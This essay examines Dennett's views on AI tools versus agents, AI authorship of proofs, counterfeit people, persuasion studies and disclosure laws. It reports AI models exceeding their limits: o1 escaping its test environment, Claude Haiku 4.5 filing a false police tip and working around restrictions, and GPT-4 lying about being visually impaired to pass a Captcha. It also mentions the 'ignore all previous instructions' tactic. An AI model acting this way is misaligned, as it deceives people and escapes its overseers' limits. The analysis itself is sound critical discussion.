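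The economic argument has held up well. The learning argument has held up only partly, because language models acquired much of their ability passively, by predicting text that people had already written. That doesn't help Dennett much, since Branwen himself noticed that GPT-3, an early language model, had learned to imitate agents this way. The proof assumes that an agent has learned when to stop acting. Branwen states this assumption, but it is a large one that sets aside much of what makes agents dangerous.

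Even a system that only gives advice may lead its owner to turn it into an agent. *Tools want to become agents* points out that when someone asks a very capable tool for the best plan, the AI itself is an unusually powerful resource for carrying it out, so the best plan may be to let the AI act.

Dennett had said designers could leave drives out of AI because drives contribute nothing important. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject this in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to their book on AI risk. They argue that engineers can't simply choose to build a docile tool, because training a system to be more effective also tends to make it more driven. In one of their examples, OpenAI's model o1 got out of its test environment to fix a broken test. This supports their claim as far as persistence at a task goes, but it is much weaker evidence for the drives Dennett had in mind,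 such as a wish to survive or to beat rivals.

### Dennett's timetable

Dennett told the Brooklyn audience that people who expected autonomous AI soon were "just wrong". He said IBM's Watson was a fraction of one percent of an intelligent, conscious AI, and that turning it into an autonomous agent would take many person-centuries of work that nobody yet knew how to do. Three months later he told Shevlin that Watson was to a genuine artificial general intelligence roughly as an abacus was to Watson, and that just holding a conversation with it would take another thousand person-centuries.

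OpenAI released ChatGPT three and a half years after that interview. By late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Digital Journal's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reported that in October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a central assumption about how hard certain logic problems are for computers. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow noted in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that OpenAI's result came with a computer-checked proof. Anthropic wrote in its paper that an internal version of its model Claude had found the core algorithm with no human input. A month later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, describes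 the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

Dennett's timetable was wrong, though his estimate of "many person-centuries" of labour may have been right. Ten thousand researchers do a hundred person-centuries of work every year, so the estimate was never a reason to expect a long wait. He also admitted to Shevlin that the success of deep learning, the method behind these systems, had left him "gobsmacked". Chalmers was cautious too, and said in the debate that AI would not reach general human intelligence within twenty years.

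The proofs are not evidence about consciousness, which was part of Dennett's comparison, and they don't show that an AI should hold responsibility. Mathematics is unusual because a computer can check the answer, so a mathematician can accept a machine's proof without trusting the machine, much as Dennett hoped people would use an oracle. A judge who receives a recommended sentence from an AI has no such check. Dennett asked his audience whether they would choose a trial by AI over a judge or jury, and thought the answer could go either way, given the evidence that judges are "all too human".

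He made a better forecast the same evening, when he said that science was moving towards results that no single person understands and that the Nobel Prizes might have to end as a consequence. A result that takes 17 million lines of Lean fits this forecast, because nobody is going to read them all.

### Who signs the proof?

Dennett's definition of a colleague mentions co-authorship, which mathematicians argued about for much of 2026. Quanta Magazine reported in *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (November 2026) that about half of new mathematics papers disclosed some contribution from AI. OpenAI publishes its papers under the company's name, and Anthropic lists Claude as the author.

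Thousands of mathematicians have signed the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorses. It reserves credit and responsibility for human beings. When mathematicians use automated methods, responsibility for the correctness of the results "remains exclusively with the human authors". According to *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), most academic publishers follow the Committee on Publication Ethics, which bars AI tools from authorship because they cannot take responsibility for a paper. Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, reaches the same conclusion on moral grounds, and argues that the human scientist has a duty to oversee the system carefully, disclose honestly what it contributed, and answer anyone who questions the work.

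This is Dennett's test, and Claude fails it, because if someone finds a mistake in a paper Claude has signed, Anthropic's staff will have to decide whether to correct or withdraw it. OpenAI's practice of naming only the company as author does better, because a company can issue a correction and suffer for a bad one, but this practice hides who did the work. When OpenAI published its paper on the Erdős unit distance problem, the company's Sébastien Bubeck defended the single corporate name, saying the result was an achievement of the whole organisation.

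Authorship also records who found something, and here the case for naming the machine is stronger. Some mathematicians refused to sign the Declaration because they would credit an AI that had produced a valid proof. Michael Harris, who helped write the Declaration, conceded in reply in *Quick clarification on authorship* that its position is a political statement and does not follow logically from a universal concept of an author. A community can reserve authorship for those who can answer for the work and still require an exact account of what the machine did.

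Bjerre (2026), in *AI Does Not Necessarily Subtract From Human Authorship*, argues that an author has never been the sole origin of a text, only the person who can answer for it. By this standard, an author can use AI heavily but must do more than sign the work, because someone who can't follow an argument can't defend it to a critic. With a computer-checked proof, the human author can at least confirm that the formal statement means what the paper claims, a step the Declaration singles out as difficult. In a field without such checks, a person who signs work that only the machine could explain is responsible for it in little more than name.

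### The false tip

On 18 July 2026 a small Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, submitted an invented tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic had told the model to think up and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. According to the company's report, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". Claude wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the website contained no description.

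The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. The police learned of it only in October, when Anthropic told them, and called the delay unacceptable. In a statement quoted in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), they said technology companies must take all appropriate steps to stop their systems from sending false information to law enforcement. Anthropic notified the agencies affected by this and similar incidents, briefed the White House, and said it was changing its training. It also switched off live internet access for its internal tests.

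Everyone involved held the company accountable, as Dennett would have wanted. Yet Claude did not behave like a tool such as a map or a calculator, since no one at Anthropic chose to contact the police, let alone lie to them. The incident belongs in Russell's middle category, and Noë's remark that a computer's intentions are our intentions doesn't fit it well.

Somebody also has to know about an action before they can answer for it. A driver who follows a bad route notices the wrong turning, but Anthropic took more than two months to detect and report what its model had done, and a company that runs agents at scale can't watch each one. Branwen's proof depends on an agent being able to stop, but most of the other behaviours in Anthropic's report were cases of what the company calls "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping.

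### Keep the tool, or give the agent a character

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants to return to something like Dennett's oracle. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories to account for the data. Another would use those theories to answer questions and estimate how uncertain each answer is. Bengio's team would not train it to imitate or please people, because they fear that such training could produce systems that deceive their users and resist being switched off.

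The proposal includes a partial answer to Chalmers. Since companies will probably build agents anyway, a Scientist AI could serve as a guardrail, estimating the chance that an agent's next action will cause harm and blocking the action if the chance is too high. Such a guardrail might have caught the false tip before Claude submitted it. But companies must be willing to pay for the extra check and accept the delay, and they remove human overseers to avoid the same kind of expense and delay. The team would also have to show that its system stays free of goals as it grows more capable, which Yudkowsky and Soares would doubt.

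Anthropic has taken nearly the opposite course. The constitution it published for Claude in January 2026 describes the values and character the company wants the model to have. It contains a few absolute prohibitions but mostly relies on judgement, because the company thinks rules fail in situations nobody foresaw when writing them. The police form is an example. The company considered training an AI to have no values of its own and simply follow directions, which is close to what Dennett recommended. Its main objection was that if such a system ever stopped obeying, it would have no other reason to behave well. It also worried that training for obedience and indifference could worsen the rest of a model's behaviour.

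Anthropic accepts that an AI with values may act on mistaken ones, and for now it asks Claude to prioritize not undermining human oversight, even over its broader ethical judgement. The document also describes Anthropic as ultimately responsible for Claude. So the company is building an AI that behaves like a colleague, while keeping the responsibility that Claude would need to be a colleague in Dennett's sense. Dennett would probably have objected that giving an AI a character invites people to trust it too much. He could also have pointed out that Anthropic was already training its models to be honest when one of them invented a murder witness.

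The argument about who should decide became public in November 2026, when Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang of Meta both said people should stay in charge. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Newsweek that it was "absurd" to suggest he favoured giving up human free will, and said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes. Axios stood by its report. *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* (Wright, 2026) also describes researchers at both companies who disagree about whether people will always be able to control the models they build.

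Amodei distinguished between an AI that governs society and one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Dennett accepted the use of AI for many such tasks, but he had warned in 2015 that people would give up control one task at a time, so the distinction gives less protection than it seems to.

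## Counterfeit people: the 2023 warning, its critics and the laws since

In 2022 the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser, working with David Schwitzgebel, tested how well a machine could imitate Dennett. They trained GPT-3 further on his writings, then put ten philosophical questions to Dennett and the model. For each question, they collected four machine answers without picking out the good ones and asked people to find Dennett's answer among the five. Twenty-five experts on Dennett's work were right 51% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing and the 80% the team had predicted. On two questions, the experts chose one of the machine's answers more often than his. A group of 302 philosophy blog readers did about as well as the experts, while 98 ordinary participants did little better than chance.

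These were short written answers from a model that is primitive by current standards, and the readers knew that most of them were fake. In *Do Counterfeit Digital People Threaten the Cognitive Elite?*, a post on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions, the philosopher John Danaher suggests that the experiment may have contributed to Dennett's warning the following spring.

### The argument in The Atlantic

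On 16 May 2023 The Atlantic published Dennett's *The Problem With Counterfeit People*, whose subtitle accused companies that generate fake people of "an immoral act of vandalism". A counterfeit person is an AI-made imitation of a human being that can pass for real. In passages that the philosophy news site Daily Nous reprinted in *Dennett on AI*, he called these imitations "the most dangerous artifacts in human history". He wanted the law to ban making them or passing them along, as it does with counterfeit money.

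Dennett's argument starts from the intentional stance, which he thought even experts could hardly resist taking towards anything that talks sensibly. He had earlier worried that this habit leads people to trust machines too much. In 2023 he worried that powerful companies and governments would exploit it, using fake people to hold our attention, play on our fears and talk us into opinions that make us easier to manipulate the next time. He thought teaching people to spot the fakes would not be enough, because they would still lose trust in one another and some would stop paying attention. He held that democracy depends on the informed consent of the governed, so he expected it to fail in either case.

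He added that these systems, unlike nuclear bombs, can reproduce. In October 2023 he explained in Tufts Now's *Daniel Dennett's Been Thinking About Thinking—and AI* that anything that copies itself accurately, with occasional changes, can evolve. Farmers domesticate animals by controlling their breeding, but rats, pigeons and bedbugs have evolved to live among people without such control. Biologists call such species synanthropic, and Dennett said that "feral synanthropic software" had already arrived.

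The appeal to evolution is the weakest part of Dennett's argument. His example was a safety test in which, he said, GPT-4 evaded control and tricked a person into solving a Captcha, a puzzle that websites use to keep bots out, by claiming to be visually impaired. GPT-4 did tell that lie, but outside evaluators had set it the task, and according to OpenAI's report on GPT-4, they found it ineffective at replicating on its own. The argument doesn't really need evolution, though, since fakes can multiply simply because swindlers and propagandists find them useful.

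His technical remedy was a watermark modelled on the EURion constellation, a pattern of small rings on banknotes that many photocopiers recognise and refuse to copy. AI companies would put an almost indelible mark in everything their systems produced, and the makers of phones, computers and televisions would install software that detected it and warned the user. He admitted that this would not be foolproof, so he also wanted "horrific penalties" for anyone who disabled a watermark or passed on material without one, and strict liability for the companies, meaning that victims would not have to prove negligence or bad intent. Companies would be liable for misuse of their products and even of "the products of their products".

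Dennett had asked for jail terms in 2017. The historian Yuval Noah Harari raised similar fears in The Economist before Dennett's 2023 essay appeared. That July, Mollman (2023) reported in *Tech execs should face '20 years in jail' for letting A.I. bots* that Harari had also called for prison sentences.

In his last interviews, Dennett ranked the loss of trust above every other AI risk. He told Tufts Now that this was more pressing than lost jobs or changes in warfare. Asked about the risks of AI in The Spectator Australia's *Daniel Dennett's last interview* (2024), he brought up the idea of a conscious AI enslaving humanity and dismissed it with "Yawn!" He was more concerned that the interviewer might be talking to a deepfake of him over Zoom.

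### Can the author of the intentional stance call anyone counterfeit?

Several commenters on Daily Nous thought Dennett's own theory of belief left him no basis for distinguishing real people from counterfeit ones. If a system has beliefs whenever it is useful to treat it as having them, a chatbot that people can usefully treat as a person seems to be as real a person as anyone else. Noetic Engines' *The unimagined preposterousness of counterfeit people* makes a related point, that a perfect counterfeit person looks very much like a philosophical zombie. Such zombies are imaginary beings that behave exactly like conscious humans but have no consciousness. Dennett had spent years arguing against them because he held that if nobody could ever tell a zombie from a conscious human, there was no difference between the two.

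The philosopher David Wallace replied in the Daily Nous discussion that the stance works by degrees. It works thoroughly for human beings and hardly at all for thermostats. It helps a little with ChatGPT, but "gives out pretty quickly". Wallace added that on Dennett's theory the stance could be equally useful for two systems even if only one was conscious, because consciousness depends on what goes on inside them. The two would still differ in some details of their behaviour, so neither would be a zombie.

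Dennett had already argued in his 1976 essay *Conditions of Personhood* that being a person takes more than having beliefs. He applied the intentional stance even to a potted ivy that "wants" to get out of the shade, but he listed six conditions for being a person. The first three are being rational, having states such as beliefs and desires, and being the object of a certain stance, and he thought these depended on one another. The other three are being able to take the same stance towards others, being able to communicate in language, and being conscious in a special way that involves examining oneself.

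Dennett drew on Harry Frankfurt for the last condition. Frankfurt argued that persons have second-order volitions, meaning that they want certain desires to govern what they do. A smoker who wishes she did not want cigarettes, and tries to change, is acting on a desire about her own desires. Frankfurt thought animals and small children could not form such volitions. When the philosopher Tim Sommers raised the objection about counterfeit people, Dennett replied by email that language models lack such higher-order desires.

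That reply was reasonable in 2023, but it may not remain so. It is a claim about particular machines, and anyone who takes the intentional stance judges a machine by its behaviour. If an AI agent regularly revised its goals after arguing with itself about them, Dennett would have to take seriously the idea that it had higher-order desires. He also conceded in 1976 that any threshold for personhood would be arbitrary, which makes his six conditions a poor basis for a criminal law.

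The case for the ban doesn't depend on whether AI has an inner life. A banknote is forged if it is passed off as coming from somewhere it didn't, however good the paper, and an AI that passes for human misleads people about its origin in the same way. Dennett seems to have accepted this by March 2024, when he spoke to researchers at the US Air Force Research Laboratory. According to the summary in Schmidt (2024), *Dr. Daniel Dennett*, he advised against insisting that systems like ChatGPT will never really understand anything, and said that the key was for nobody to be fooled. Danaher similarly says that much of Dennett's worry would remain even if the fakes were equivalent to people, because whoever controlled them could still deploy them in armies.

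The 1976 essay also helps explain what is wrong with arguing with a counterfeit person. Dennett held that persons can persuade each other by giving reasons, and that someone who cannot be argued out of a course of action cannot be responsible for it. A bot that an advertiser has instructed to defend a product may answer every objection politely, but no objection will change its position. The customer can be persuaded, and wrongly thinks the bot can be too.

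### Forged money, informed voters and threatened elites

Eric Schliesser, a former student of Dennett's who had commented on a draft of the essay, took Dennett's fears seriously but doubted his account of history and his political theory. In *Counterfeit digital persons* (2023), Schliesser argues that rulers punished forgery so harshly mainly because it threatened their control over money and taxes. Forged coins sometimes helped trade where genuine ones were scarce, and governments abolished the death penalty for forgery in the nineteenth century as power passed to parliaments. These points undermine Dennett's suggestion that societies have always punished forgers severely to protect trust.

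It gives less support to the claim that counterfeit people are harmless. Someone holding a forged coin may lose nothing, because a coin that everybody accepts will still buy bread, but someone who accepts a fake financial adviser loses more the longer the deception lasts.

Schliesser also denies that democracy depends on informed consent, which he thinks is probably impossible in a large society. In his view, parties, newspapers, interest groups and officials make up for what individual voters don't know. He is probably right about how democracies work, but these institutions need to know what real people think. A party that receives ten thousand letters from invented constituents, or a reporter who interviews an invented witness, will pass the error on to those who rely on them.

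Schliesser's most useful warning concerns enforcement. People who fear deception may accept so many identity checks that they lose the benefits of an open society, so he wanted lawmakers to weigh the risk of surveillance from the start. The comparison with banknotes makes this risk clearer than Dennett did. Central banks have an interest in putting the EURion pattern on genuine notes, but Dennett's watermark would go on the fakes, and criminals have every reason to leave it off. If marking the fakes fails, the obvious alternative is to certify real people, which would mean asking them to prove that they are human before they can speak online.

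Danaher suggests that academics and other educated professionals might fear AI because it erodes their advantage, and that talk of fake persons might distract from this economic change. He cites early studies in which generative AI raised the productivity of less skilled workers most and sometimes barely helped the highly skilled. He admits that he is speculating about motives, that the studies may not hold up, and that the owners of AI companies may gain far more than any worker.

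Even if he is right about the motive, the warning could still be true. The criticism also doesn't apply to Dennett's position, because an AI that helps a junior employee write a better report is the kind of intelligent tool Dennett wanted, and a ban on counterfeit people wouldn't prohibit it.

### Does the disguise do the work?

Danaher and Sommers ask whether the harms depend on AI posing as people. An AI might manipulate people just as well while admitting that it is an AI. Researchers have now tested both how well AI can pass for human and how well it can persuade.

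Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, used Turing's original arrangement, in which an interrogator exchanges messages with a person and a machine at the same time and then decides which is the person. They recruited 126 students and 158 online participants and analysed 1,023 games of up to five minutes. When they told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture, interrogators took it for the human 73% of the time. When they told it only to convince the interrogator that it was human, its score fell to 36%. Eliza, a chatbot from the 1960s, scored 23%.

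The disguise took only some extra written instructions. Interrogators who knew more about language models or used chatbots more often did not consistently do better, which fits Dennett's view that the habit is hard to resist. Most interrogators made small talk, which worked less well than saying something bizarre or telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions. They also knew that one of the two strangers they were talking to was a machine. People outside an experiment rarely have that warning, so they may do even worse, though they might also detect a machine after talking to it for longer.

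*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader across 18,978 conversations. In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation. The strongest human group was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the topics and did about eight hours of paid research. They shifted opinion by 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI shifted it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group. The AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for charity.

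The researchers traced this advantage to the amount of information the AI could supply. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the team made the AI write at human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it (a difference of 0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). This matters for Dennett's argument because an AI has to accept the same limits to pass for human, and would therefore lose its advantage over the best human persuaders. A company could still run thousands of these disguised systems at once, each about as persuasive as a champion debater, whereas no political campaign could hire that many champion debaters.

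Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with human persuaders. A direct test would instead compare an AI that admitted to being one with an AI that posed as a person. Still, their finding about information suggests that Danaher and Sommers are probably right about political opinion, where arguments and facts seem to account for most of the persuasion. An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), found that talking with an AI was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a message it had written, and that over a third of one model's effect remained a month later. If Danaher and Sommers are right, a label saying "I am an AI" would do little to protect voters, although *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) offers some hope that brief teaching can.

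Fraud is different because it depends entirely on a false identity. In *We URGENTLY need a federal law forbidding AI from impersonating humans*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus repeats a second-hand account of a Canadian who lost hundreds of thousands of dollars to a deepfaked video of Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister. A label identifying the video as fake would have ruined that scheme. None of these experiments tested Dennett's largest fear, that people will stop trusting one another. They recorded changes of opinion, donations and guesses about who was human. Researchers would have to follow people for much longer to find out whether meeting fakes makes them doubt their neighbours.

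### Disclosure laws and Dennett's ban

The laws that come closest to Dennett's proposal mostly require disclosure. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Companies whose systems generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a form that machines can detect. Anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake must say that it is artificial, though the duty is lighter for evident art and satire. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving generators already on the market longer to add the marks. The penalty is a fine rather than prison, up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

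Since 2019, California has banned using a bot to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote. A clear disclosure is enough to avoid liability. The law applies only where there is an intent to deceive, whereas Dennett wanted strict liability, which doesn't depend on intent. A second law, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which people use for friendship and emotional support. If a reasonable person might take one for human, the operator must say that it isn't. During long conversations, the operator must also remind users it knows to be minors at least every three hours. People harmed by a violation can sue.

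The state's AI Transparency Act is closer to Dennett's watermark. It requires large AI companies to put hidden marks in the images, video and audio their systems generate. Under a 2025 amendment, makers of new cameras and phones will also have to let users mark recordings as authentic, starting in 2028. This enlists the device makers, as Dennett hoped, but it puts part of the burden on genuine recordings, much as central banks put security marks on genuine banknotes. If unmarked recordings come to look suspicious, people may be less likely to believe a witness who filmed something on an old phone.

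There is little sign that Dennett inspired any of this. California passed its bot law in 2018 and the European Commission proposed a duty to disclose chatbots in 2021, both before his 2023 warning. But he clearly influenced Marcus. Dennett sent him the manuscript the night before Marcus testified to the US Senate in May 2023. In 2026 Marcus called for a federal law against presenting machine output as human. He also wanted to stop chatbots from using the first person and to forbid deepfakes of living people without their consent, with exceptions for obvious parody. He complained that the federal government was trying to weaken the states' power to regulate AI. A narrower federal bill, the GUARD Act, introduced in the Senate in October 2025, would have required chatbots to regularly disclose to users that they are not human and barred minors from AI companions.

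A disclosure rule and a ban on counterfeits treat an honest company much the same. If the aim is to keep people from being fooled, a chatbot that plainly identifies itself is not a counterfeit, and Dennett's objection to its charming manner has to rest on his older complaint about false advertising. The two approaches differ most in who is liable when a user is dishonest. In Jones and Bergen's experiment, the researchers wrote the instructions that made GPT-4.5 convincingly imitate a young person. If a swindler did the same, a disclosure law would mainly apply to the swindler, who may be abroad and impossible to identify. Dennett's strict liability would also apply to OpenAI, which can be found and can pay damages.

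That would give companies a strong reason to make their models harder to disguise, but it would be a heavy burden on those that release models for anyone to download. Jones and Bergen also tested Meta's Llama 3.1, which people can run on their own machines, and interrogators took it for the human 56% of the time when it was given a character to play. Meta can't monitor what people do with their copies or stop them from removing a watermark. If it had to pay for every fraud they committed, it would probably stop releasing such models, and the researchers and small businesses that use them honestly would lose them too.
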